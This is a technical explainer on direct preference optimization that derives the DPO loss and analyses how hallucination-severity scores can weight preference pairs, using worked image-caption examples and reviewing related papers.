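# Weighting preference pairs by error severity in direct preference optimization

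## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another AI model has judged better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the older procedure, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

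The DPO loss takes into account which of two responses is preferred, but not how severe the errors in the rejected one are. A description of a photograph may be rejected because it names a wrong color or because it mentions a person who is not there, and the loss is the same function in both cases. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected to this in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* and added a graded score for error severity to the loss. Such a score can multiply the loss for the whole pair, set a margin or a temperature for the pair, or act only on the rejected response. These choices have different effects because of how the standard DPO loss is built.

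### Pairs and preferences

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). In the original method, the language model writes both responses and people pick the better one. Xiao and colleagues automated this process for image descriptions. One model marks the false statements in a description, and a second model rewrites the description without them. The rewrite becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one. The two responses in such a pair tend to share much of their wording.

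As an example, two preference pairs share a photograph of a man repairing a green bicycle on a sidewalk, a prompt asking for a description, and the chosen caption "A man repairs a green bicycle on the sidewalk." In the color pair, the rejected caption is "A man repairs a blue bicycle on the sidewalk." In the child pair, it is "A man and a child repair a green bicycle on the sidewalk." Xiao and colleagues score minor errors 1, moderate errors 2 and major errors 3. On that scale, the blue bicycle has severity $S = 1$ and the invented child has $S = 3$.

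To learn from such pairs, DPO needs an assumption about where preferences come from. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeler prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

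Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% probability if the difference is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, object that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a preference and not its extent. This slightly overstates the model's limitation, since a larger reward difference does mean a more lopsided vote. But the objection is right about the data, because a preference pair records only which response won, and the reward difference could be 0.5 or 5. Collecting more votes would hardly help with the bicycle, because almost anyone looking at the photograph would pick the correct caption in both pairs. Both vote shares would be near 100%, where the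 logistic curve is so flat that a large increase in the reward difference barely changes the vote share.

### From a reward to a loss

RLHF looks for a policy $\pi$ (a language model, regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt) that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training, usually after a round of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt the objective is

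$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the log-ratio

$$u(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and the temperature $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

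This problem has an exact solution. The objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta u(y)$, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing the average of $u(y) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize simplifies to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

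In practice $Z(x)$ is out of reach, since it is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. DPO gets around it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, u(y) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $u(y)$ is the log-ratio under the optimal policy. The unknown term belongs to the prompt and is the same for every response to it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards:

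$$\big[\beta u(y_w) + \beta\log Z(x)\big] - \big[\beta u(y_l) + \beta\log Z(x)\big] = \beta\big[u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big] = \beta\Delta.$$

$Z(x)$ has disappeared, and what remains is $\beta$ times the gap $\Delta = u(y_w) - u(y_l)$.

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the reward difference because it appears in both rewards with the same coefficient. If the chosen response's reward were multiplied by $a$ and the rejected response's by $b$ (both equal 1 in the plain loss), the difference would contain $(a-b)\,\beta\log Z(x)$, an unknown amount that varies from prompt to prompt. A variant of DPO that rescales only one reward has to account for this term.

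Both responses must also answer the same prompt. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe methods that break this condition. These methods pair one caption with two images, treating it as chosen for the correct image and rejected for an altered one. Each image has its own normalizer $Z$, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two normalizers stays in the formula. The methods omit this term anyway, and Deng and colleagues argue that the omission shifts the decision boundary by an uncontrolled amount for each training example. They fix this by putting both images into one prompt, which makes the normalizers equal again.

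The last step puts the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. There is no reward model left to fit, and the language model does not have to generate anything while it trains.

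The derivation is exact only if the policy can represent any distribution. No network with a finite number of parameters can do this, so for real models the derivation is a guide. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the model cannot express the true reward, DPO settles on the closest reward it can express, and "closest" depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. They construct a case with three responses and a single adjustable parameter, in which many comparisons between the second-best and the worst response lead the model to favor the second-best over the best. Its average reward ends up below that of the reference model, even with unlimited, perfectly clean labels.

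### The gradient

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient. For one pair the gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta u(y_w) - \nabla_\theta u(y_l)\big].$$

The bracketed term points toward a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The reference model's parameters never change, so each gradient in the bracket is simply that of the response's log-probability under the model being trained. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the probability that the current model, read as a Bradley-Terry model, assigns to the wrong order. It is large for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly and shrinks toward zero as the gap $\Delta$ grows. The temperature $\beta$ scales the whole step.

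Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default, and *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) used the same value to train a model that describes images. With this value, at a gap of 0, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$ and the gradient factor $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. At a gap of 10, the scaled gap is 1, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.313$ and the factor is $0.1 \times 0.269 \approx 0.027$.

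A gap of 10 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what they were under the reference model. Although this ratio is large, a change of 10 is modest relative to the log-probabilities of whole responses, which often run to minus several hundred. At this gap, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen by less than half, so with a small $\beta$ training keeps separating a pair long after the model ranks it correctly.

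The shrinking factor helps keep the model's output coherent. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this factor. When asked to summarize forum posts, the model trained this way wrote a few sensible words and then repeated "when" until the end of the output.

### The same push for a color and a child

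When training starts, the model is identical to the reference model. All log-ratios are zero, and so are all gaps. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) spells out, every pair then has the weight $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. For the two bicycle pairs this gives:

| | Color pair | Child pair |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score $S$ | 1 | 3 |
| Gap $\Delta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Gradient factor ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

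The bracket in the gradient differs between the two updates because the rejected captions contain different words, but the factor in front of it is the same, and $S$ does not appear in the formula.

Later in training the factors diverge, but for a reason unrelated to severity. Suppose that after some steps the child pair has a gap of 10 and the color pair a gap of 2. Their factors are then 0.027 and 0.045, so the minor error gets the stronger push. If the gaps were swapped, the major error would get it. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this unevenness by training two sizes of the small language model GPT-2 on 1,000 pairs and adding up the weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ that each pair received. Early on, the top tenth of the pairs held about 11% of the total, close to an even split. After 1,000 passes through the data (far more than anyone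 uses in practice), their share was 40 to 44%. DPO thus already weights pairs by how hard they are for the model to separate. A pair can be hard because the captions are nearly alike or because the label is wrong, and neither has much to do with how badly the rejected caption would mislead a reader.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen response's probability falls during training while the gap grows. Suppose training takes the color pair from $u(y_w) = u(y_l) = 0$ to $u(y_w) = -3$ and $u(y_l) = -13$. The gap is 10 and the loss is 0.313, the same as if the log-ratios had moved to $+5$ and $-5$. But the correct caption now has only $e^{-3}$, about 5%,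 of the probability it started with. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses to the same prompt have gained whatever the two captions lost.

Measured cases look much like the invented one. Sasaki and Sato tracked GPT-2 Medium as it trained on 100 pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the average log-probability fell for both the chosen responses (from −247.2 to −308.3) and the rejected ones (from −258.9 to −436.9), and the average gap grew by about 117. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, cite eleven earlier papers on the effect and offer a partial explanation. The DPO loss can also be derived from a different objective, whose penalty applies only to the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, which is likely when the dataset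 holds two responses per prompt, every optimal policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability.

How much harm this does depends on where the probability goes. If it moves to a paraphrase of the correct caption, the shift is harmless, and Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. They also found catastrophic cases. Training the small language model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their analysis found that the chosen response's probability tends to fall more when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more alike. Captions that differ in a single word may be prone to this, but shared wording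 is not a reliable test. In their experiments, a measure computed from the model's hidden states identified the pairs responsible, but measures based on overlapping tokens did not.

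## What a severity score measures

The DPO loss has no term for how bad an error is, so a severity score must come from outside it. Developers have taken such scores from annotation rubrics, human ratings, reward models, automatic verifiers and other language models. These scores often have similar names but measure different things. Some grade the errors in one response, while others measure how far apart the two responses are, how likely the label is to be right, or how hard the pair is for the model.

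### Severity and three related quantities

The severity score $S(x,y)$ grades a single response $y$ by how badly its errors would mislead someone who relied on it. Preference strength is how much better the chosen response $y_w$ is than the rejected response $y_l$. It would equal $S(x,y_l) - S(x,y_w)$ if only errors mattered, but usefulness, clarity and tone usually count too. Label reliability is the probability that the recorded order is correct. Difficulty is how poorly the model being trained separates the pair. One measure of it is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which plain DPO already uses as a weight.

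In the child pair, the rejected caption has severity 3 and the chosen caption has severity 0, so the preference strength, counted in severity points, is also 3. The label is almost certainly right. The difficulty starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 once the gap reaches 10. Severity and strength coincide here only because the chosen caption contains no errors. The differences become visible if one thing about a pair changes at a time:

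| Change | Severity of the rejected response | Preference strength | Label reliability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model further | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Replace the chosen response with a worse one | Same | Falls | Often falls | Changes |
| Swap the labels "chosen" and "rejected" | Becomes the other response's score | Changes sign | $p$ becomes $1-p$ | $d$ becomes $1-d$ |

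### Pairs on which the quantities disagree

Suppose both captions mention the invented child. The chosen one is "A man and a child repair a green bicycle on the sidewalk," and the rejected one has "blue" in place of "green." The rejected caption still contains a major error, but the chosen caption is better only in the bicycle's color. A pair weight equal to the rejected caption's severity would triple the push toward "green" without discouraging the mention of the child. Both captions open with "A man and a child repair a," so the log-probabilities of those words cancel in the gap, whatever the pair's weight.

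Xiao and colleagues' rewriting step is meant to rule out such pairs, but it sometimes fails. Alqahtani and colleagues had two language models check the 8,386 released pairs against the images. Both models turned down 568 pairs (6.8%), or 1,254 (15%) when the prompt included two worked examples. In one of those examples, the rejected description puts a bicycle beside a man on a bench, and the rewrite turns the bicycle into a motorcycle and adds an unsupported park. The rejected description has moderate severity, but the rewrite is hardly better, so the preference strength is close to zero. Not all the pairs that the models turned down are like this, because the prompt also told them to reject rewrites that lose correct content.

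*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) handles shared errors by comparing labels. Its method labels each response as factual or not and swaps the two responses in a pair if the chosen one is less factual. It adds a margin when the labels differ and uses plain DPO when they match, so the margin reflects preference strength only on factuality. A binary label is too coarse to grade severity, though. If the chosen caption has the wrong color and the rejected one has the invented child, both are labeled not factual, and the pair gets no extra emphasis.

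A response can also be obviously worse without being wrong. The caption "A man, a bicycle, a man, a bicycle" contains no false statement, so its severity is 0. Yet nearly everyone would prefer a proper sentence, so preference strength and label reliability are both high. If $S$ multiplies the loss, this pair has weight 0 and drops out of training. That may be acceptable for a project concerned only with false statements, but a model also has to learn to avoid writing like this, or like the repeated "when" in the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, which was not a factual error either.

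Severity is also hard to score when annotators disagree about whether there is an error. Suppose the photograph shows a dark shape behind the man, which six out of ten annotators take for a bag and four take for a child. A caption that mentions a child contains a major error if the majority is right. But if the minority is right, that caption is the better one, and the pair trains the model to leave out a child who is there. The score could be 3, because the error would be major, or lower, because it may not be an error. Multiplying 3 by a reliability of 0.6 gives 1.8, close to the score of an undisputed moderate error. However, about four in ten pairs like the disputed one would train the model in the wrong direction, while an undisputed pair always trains it in the right one.

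### The three-level rubric

Hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), a method from Xiao and colleagues, uses a rubric that grades an error by how much it affects a viewer's understanding of the scene. A minor error (1 point) concerns a small detail and doesn't affect the viewer's overall understanding. A moderate error (2 points) gets a noticeable detail wrong, but the viewer still understands the scene. A major error (3 points) is a significant mistake or fabrication that fundamentally changes that understanding.

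To apply the rubric, they collected 6,000 responses from the model they wanted to correct. Of these, 5,000 were descriptions of photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have labeled the objects and their positions. The other 1,000 were answers to questions about such photographs. GPT-4 graded the descriptions, and GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, graded the answers. For each sentence with an error, the grader recorded the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), a severity score, and a reason for both.

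GPT-4 graded the descriptions without seeing the photographs. It used a text list of the labeled objects and their positions, which Xiao and colleagues considered more accurate than the image itself. Such a list is good evidence that a child mentioned in a description is not in the scene, but it seems a weaker basis for judging how much the invented child would change a viewer's impression.

Next, they trained an open vision-language model on these annotations, with error-free sentences scored 0. This detector then marked and scored the errors in new responses, and another open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, rewrote them. The severity scores in the preference data thus come from a model trained to reproduce GPT-4's grades. They added this step to save money. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 preference pairs at $600 with their pipeline, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with human annotators.

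Small changes in a rubric's wording can move an error from one level to another. Alqahtani and colleagues rewrote the rubric for their annotation prompts. Their major level covers errors about a central object, count, action or relation that substantially change the answer. Attributes such as color appear only at the moderate level. If a model wrongly answers "blue" when asked what color a bicycle is, the whole answer is wrong, but on a literal reading of the new wording the error is moderate at most. The original wording would allow a 3 if a color can "fundamentally" alter the understanding of a scene. Alqahtani and colleagues caution that severity here is an annotation scale, not a calibrated measure of real-world risk.

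### Ratings, reward gaps and teacher models

Human ratings measure severity if people grade the errors in each response. If people rate overall quality instead, the difference between two ratings measures preference strength. On a five-point scale, a pair rated 5 and 3 has the same difference as a pair rated 3 and 1, but only the second pair contains a response that the raters thought very bad. A response can also get a 1 for different reasons. For example, it might mention a child who doesn't exist, or refuse to answer.

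A reward-model gap is the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two responses. It also measures preference strength and is affected by disagreement among labelers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 60% of labelers prefer the chosen response, the reward difference that fits their votes is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The vote may be close because the responses are about equally good, or because one response seems to contain a major error and the labelers disagree about whether it does. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases. Nearly unanimous votes, as on the two original bicycle pairs, are no more informative about severity.

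The documentation of Swift, a toolkit for fine-tuning models, uses "difficulty" in a different sense from the one defined above. It describes a reward-model loss with a margin that the user supplies for each pair in a column of the dataset, and says the margin distinguishes samples of different "difficulty levels." This margin is not difficulty in the earlier sense because the user fixes it before training and it does not change as the model learns. The same column could equally hold a difference between ratings or a severity score.

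He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, tried to record these quantities separately. They had three language models annotate 59,960 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts and responses. For each pair, a model names the main category of difference (safety, factuality, instruction following, reasoning, helpfulness or style). It then scores, from 0 to 1, the size of the difference (magnitude) and its confidence that the difference is real and the label justified. Magnitude is a preference strength because it compares two responses, while confidence estimates how reliable the label is.

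Each teacher annotates every pair with three differently worded prompts, and the wording does not always separate the quantities clearly. One prompt tells the teacher to assess magnitude and confidence independently, but also to set both low when it can't give an objective reason for the preference. Another suggests setting magnitude low if a slight improvement to the rejected response would probably reverse the preference. With the bicycle captions, the result depends on what counts as slight. Deleting "and a child" makes the rejected caption identical to the chosen one. This is a large improvement in meaning but a small edit, and judged by the amount of editing, the invented child is about as trivial as the wrong color.

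After collecting the three fields, He and colleagues multiply magnitude by confidence and convert the product into a temperature for the pair:

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times (\text{magnitude} \times \text{confidence}).$$

A large difference that the teacher reports with low confidence (magnitude 0.9, confidence 0.5) and a medium difference that it reports with high confidence (magnitude 0.5, confidence 0.9) both have a product of 0.45 and a temperature of about 0.15. The formula does not use the category. One of He and colleagues' design goals is to avoid collapsing reliability and magnitude into one score. The stored annotations keep the two separate, but the loss uses only the combined number. An auditor can still check the stored fields to find out why a pair has a low temperature, which would be impossible if the teachers had given only a single score.

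### Scores that mix in difficulty

Some scores presented as measures of error also depend on what the model finds hard. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define severity partly through a self-check. They show the model an erroneous sentence from its own description of an image and ask whether it contains a hallucination. If the model recognizes the error, the sentence scores 0.5. If not, they ask again and include GPT-4V's explanation of what is wrong. The sentence scores 1 if the model now recognizes the error and 1.5 if it still doesn't. They then multiply the self-check score by an error-type score. This second score is 1 for a single kind of error, plus 0.5 for each additional kind, and is multiplied by 1.2 if the sentence contains an error about an object.

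Under this scheme, the blue bicycle can score 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and the invented child can score 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8. If the model cannot recognize the color error even with the explanation but notices the invented child at once, the color error counts as 2.5 times as severe. Such reversals may not be rare. Only 6.1% of the sentences with errors contained more than one kind, so for the rest, the self-check can change the score by up to a factor of 3, while the kind of error changes it by at most 20%. Xu and colleagues reasonably want the model to concentrate on stubborn errors, but some of these may be trivial to the reader.

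Mathematics offers a way to grade errors without asking a model for an overall judgment. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a verifier that compares a worked solution with a reference solution. It produces six error scores, covering drift from the reference content, missing or redundant steps, the order of steps, contradictions between steps, wrong formulas or arithmetic, and the final answer. Software for symbolic algebra helps to separate slips from misconceptions, so using the formula for an area where the problem asks for a perimeter costs more than an addition mistake. A weighted sum of the six scores gives the "wrongness" of the solution, which is a severity score in the sense used here. The starting point for the training weight is

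$$w_{\text{raw}} = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{p}{100},$$

where $c$ is a confidence score for the solution, for instance from the model's answer probability, and $p$ is its perplexity, which is higher the more surprising the text is to the model. Suppose two solutions both have a wrongness of 0.5. One has confidence 0.9 and perplexity 5, so its raw weight is 0.65. The other has confidence 0.4 and perplexity 60, and its raw weight is 1.7. The errors are equally bad, but one weight is 2.6 times the other. The confidence term also works against the way Lu and colleagues choose their rejected solutions, since they look for flawed solutions in which the model has high confidence and then give extra weight to low confidence. They later normalize and clip the weights, which limits the extremes but doesn't separate the ingredients.

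Other methods weight by difficulty openly. Qiu and colleagues, in *DA-DPO*, estimate how hard each pair is and reduce the weight of easy ones to limit overfitting. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, train models to write short programs for clinical formulas, and pair each faulty program with a correct one. Their weight is

$$w = 1 - \frac{|\pi(y_w\mid x) - \pi(y_l\mid x)|}{\pi(y_w\mid x) + \pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

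If the model finds both programs equally probable, $w = 1$. If one is ten times as probable as the other, $w \approx 0.18$, even when the faulty program is the more probable one. The DPO factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, by contrast, keeps rising as the gap moves further in the wrong direction, so these two measures of difficulty can disagree about a pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round. Ming and colleagues recompute their weights after every pass through the data, which makes sense because difficulty changes as the model trains. Recomputing severity would be pointless because it stays the same.

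The example of a hard pair shows why people confuse difficulty with severity. A program with a missing step looks plainly different from the correct one, while a program with a wrong unit-conversion factor may differ from it by a single constant. The wrong factor is harder to learn from, and it could also be more dangerous, because confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose a thousandfold, whereas a program that lacks a step may simply crash. In that case, the harder pair would also contain the more severe error. But the formula doesn't take the dose into account, and it would give the same weight to an equally subtle error in the text the program prints.

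### From sentence scores to one number

Most descriptions have several sentences, while the loss needs one score for the whole response. In HSA-DPO, Xiao and colleagues average over all $T$ sentences and count clean ones as 0:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j.$$

If a description has five sentences and the only error is the invented child, then $S = (3+0+0+0+0)/5 = 0.6$. In their reimplementation, Alqahtani and colleagues describe an average over only the errors that have a score. This description has one such error, so $S = 3$, five times as high for the same text. The table gives both averages, the sum and the maximum for some other descriptions, assuming at most one error per sentence.

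| Description | Average over all sentences | Average over errors | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences, one major error | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 sentences, one major error | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 sentences, three minor errors | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 sentences, one major and one minor error | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 sentences, five major errors | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of sentences because a sum would tend to grow with the length of the description, and training could then reward brevity instead of accuracy. But the average measures the density of errors more than their severity. Adding five error-free sentences halves the score for the invented child, although a reader would still believe that a child was there. Three minor errors also count as much as one major error.

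Averaging severity only over errors prevents correct text from diluting the score. The description with the invented child scores 3 however much correct text it contains. But adding a minor error lowers its score from 3 to 2, so the score can fall when a response gets worse. Xu and colleagues' score has the same defect because it averages only over sentences with errors, weighting each by its length in tokens. Using the maximum severity would avoid this, but it would give one major error the same score as five.

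The choice of average also determines where the scores fall relative to 1. This matters because the HSA-DPO loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by $S$, and $S = 1$ gives plain DPO. For the description with the invented child, a score of 0.6 shrinks the log-ratio and a score of 3 triples it. According to the README for the code that Xiao and colleagues released, the loss by default uses only the rejected response's score, not the chosen one's. The README doesn't give the range of the scores. Alqahtani and colleagues use the released scores unchanged in their direct reproduction of HSA-DPO, so the values in that run can't be inferred from their own formula, which averages over errors.

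When a response has no numerical severity scores, the averaging code of Alqahtani and colleagues returns 0. A response with errors that nobody scored therefore gets the same severity as a response without errors.

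## Severity as a weight on the whole pair

The simplest way to use a severity score is to multiply each pair's DPO loss by a number $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\,w\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

The pair weight $w$ might be the severity of the rejected response (1, 2 or 3 on the rubric) or some increasing function of it. The developer fixes it before training, so it passes into the gradient as a constant:

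$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_w = -\,w\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta.$$

The last factor, the gradient of the gap, is the bracket from the plain DPO gradient, so the weight changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. With $w = S$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient factor at the start of training is 0.05 for the color pair and 0.15 for the child pair. The gradient factor still shrinks as the model separates the captions. The child pair's factor falls to 0.05, the color pair's starting value, once its gap reaches about 16.

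Some methods compute the weight from the model being trained instead. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes one of them, weighted preference optimization, which treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking the weight rather than by separating the responses. Training can't shrink a severity score fixed in advance, because the score doesn't depend on the model.

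### A weight of 3 is three copies of the pair

The training loss is a sum over pairs. If the child pair appears three times in the dataset, its three identical terms add up to $-3\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which is the loss of one copy with weight 3. Fractional weights can be rescaled to whole numbers of copies. For example, weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are equivalent to one, two and three copies with half the learning rate.

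In practice, giving a pair weight 3 differs slightly from including three copies of it, because training updates the model on small batches. The copies usually land in different batches, so the first has already widened the gap a little by the time the second comes up. A single pair with weight 3 has its full effect in one update.

Multiplying every weight by the same number changes little. It acts like changing the learning rate, and optimizers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, cancel most of the effect. The ratios between weights matter more than their overall scale, at least when the loss has no other terms.

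Three copies of the child pair contain no more information about how bad the invented child is than one copy does. They only repeat which response is preferred. Whether a severity weight changes what the model finally learns therefore depends on whether extra copies of the pair would change it.

### When the weight changes the optimum

Suppose annotators compare two responses $a$ and $b$ many times and prefer $a$ with probability $p$. (Real datasets seldom repeat a comparison, but a model generalizes across similar ones, and $p$ can stand for the share of similar pairs that go the same way.) Let $z = \beta[u(a) - u(b)]$ be the scaled gap, and assume that the model is flexible enough to give $z$ any value. If every comparison has the same weight $w$, whichever response wins, the expected loss is

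$$-\,w\big[\,p\log\sigma(z) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-z)\,\big],$$

and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $w[\sigma(z) - p]$. This is zero when $\sigma(z) = p$, or

$$z = \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best scaled gap does not depend on the weight $w$. For $p = 0.7$, it is 0.85 whether $w$ is 1 or 3. A weight based on the size of the severity difference, $|S(a) - S(b)|$, also leaves the optimum unchanged, because it is the same whichever response is preferred.

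Almost everyone prefers the correct bicycle caption, so $p$ is close to 1. At $p = 1$ no finite gap minimizes the loss, and the weight only affects how fast the gap grows. The weight still matters in a run that stops after one or two passes through the data, though its effect can fade in long training.

The result is different if the weight is the severity of whichever response lost. When $a$ wins, the comparison has weight $S_b$, and when $b$ wins, it has weight $S_a$. The expected loss becomes

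$$-\,p\,S_b\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\,S_a\log\sigma(-z).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p\,S_b\,\sigma(-z) = (1-p)\,S_a\,\sigma(z)$. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$,

$$e^z = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{S_b}{S_a}, \qquad z = \operatorname{logit} p + \log\frac{S_b}{S_a}.$$

If $p = 0.7$, $S_b = 3$ and $S_a = 1$, the odds rise from $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$ to $2.1/0.3 = 7$, so the fitted preference probability rises from 0.70 to $7/8 = 0.875$. The scaled gap rises from 0.85 to 1.95. With $\beta = 0.1$, the unscaled gap rises from 8.5 to 19.5.

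Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the reward difference $r(a) - r(b)$, so the optimal scaled gap is the difference between $r(a) - \log S_a$ and $r(b) - \log S_b$. Weighting by the loser's severity is therefore equivalent to subtracting $\log S$ from every response's reward. This multiplies each response's unnormalized probability under the optimal policy by $S^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's severity from 1 to 3 divides its unnormalized probability by $3^{10}$, about 59,000. The corresponding change in the log-ratio is about 11, which is about as much as an ordinary DPO run produces.

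It's debatable whether this is desirable. If annotators vote on general impression and overlook severity, a penalty for severe errors corrects for that. But if they already voted against the invented child because it was a serious error, the weight counts the severity twice. The weight can also overturn the vote. With the severities swapped ($S_a = 3$, $S_b = 1$), the fitted probability for $a$ falls to 0.44, although 70% of annotators preferred it. And $\sigma(z)$ no longer estimates how often people prefer $a$, so the trained model can't also be used to predict preferences.

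The photograph with the dark shape, which six annotators take for a bag and four for a child, is a less artificial case. In six of ten comparisons, the losing caption mentions a child where the annotator sees a bag, an error with severity 3. In the other four, the losing caption calls a child a bag. If the grader scores that error as moderate, with severity 2, the odds for "bag" become $(0.6 \times 3)/(0.4 \times 2) = 2.25$, and the fitted probability is 0.69, higher than the 0.6 share of annotators who see a bag. If the grader scores both errors 3, the weights cancel and the probability stays at 0.6.

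If response $a$ has no errors, then $S_a = 0$ and every comparison that $a$ loses has weight zero. The optimal gap is then infinite, even if 30% of annotators preferred $b$. A weight such as $1 + \alpha S$, with a positive constant $\alpha$, avoids this.

### A model that cannot fit every pair

Both results assume a model that can set each gap independently. Real models share parameters across all pairs, so a training step that helps with one pair may hurt another. The weights then affect how the model trades off one pair against another, even if each pair's weight is the same whichever response is preferred.

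As Gopalan and colleagues prove, the "closest" reward on which DPO then settles is the function $r$, among those the model can express, that minimizes

$$\sum n_{a,a'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(a \succ a')\,\|\,P_r(a \succ a')\big).$$

Here $P^*$ is the true preference probability, $P_r$ is the one implied by $r$, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them, and $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which comparisons the model fits well. A weight is equivalent to a count, so severity weights enter the formula in the same place.

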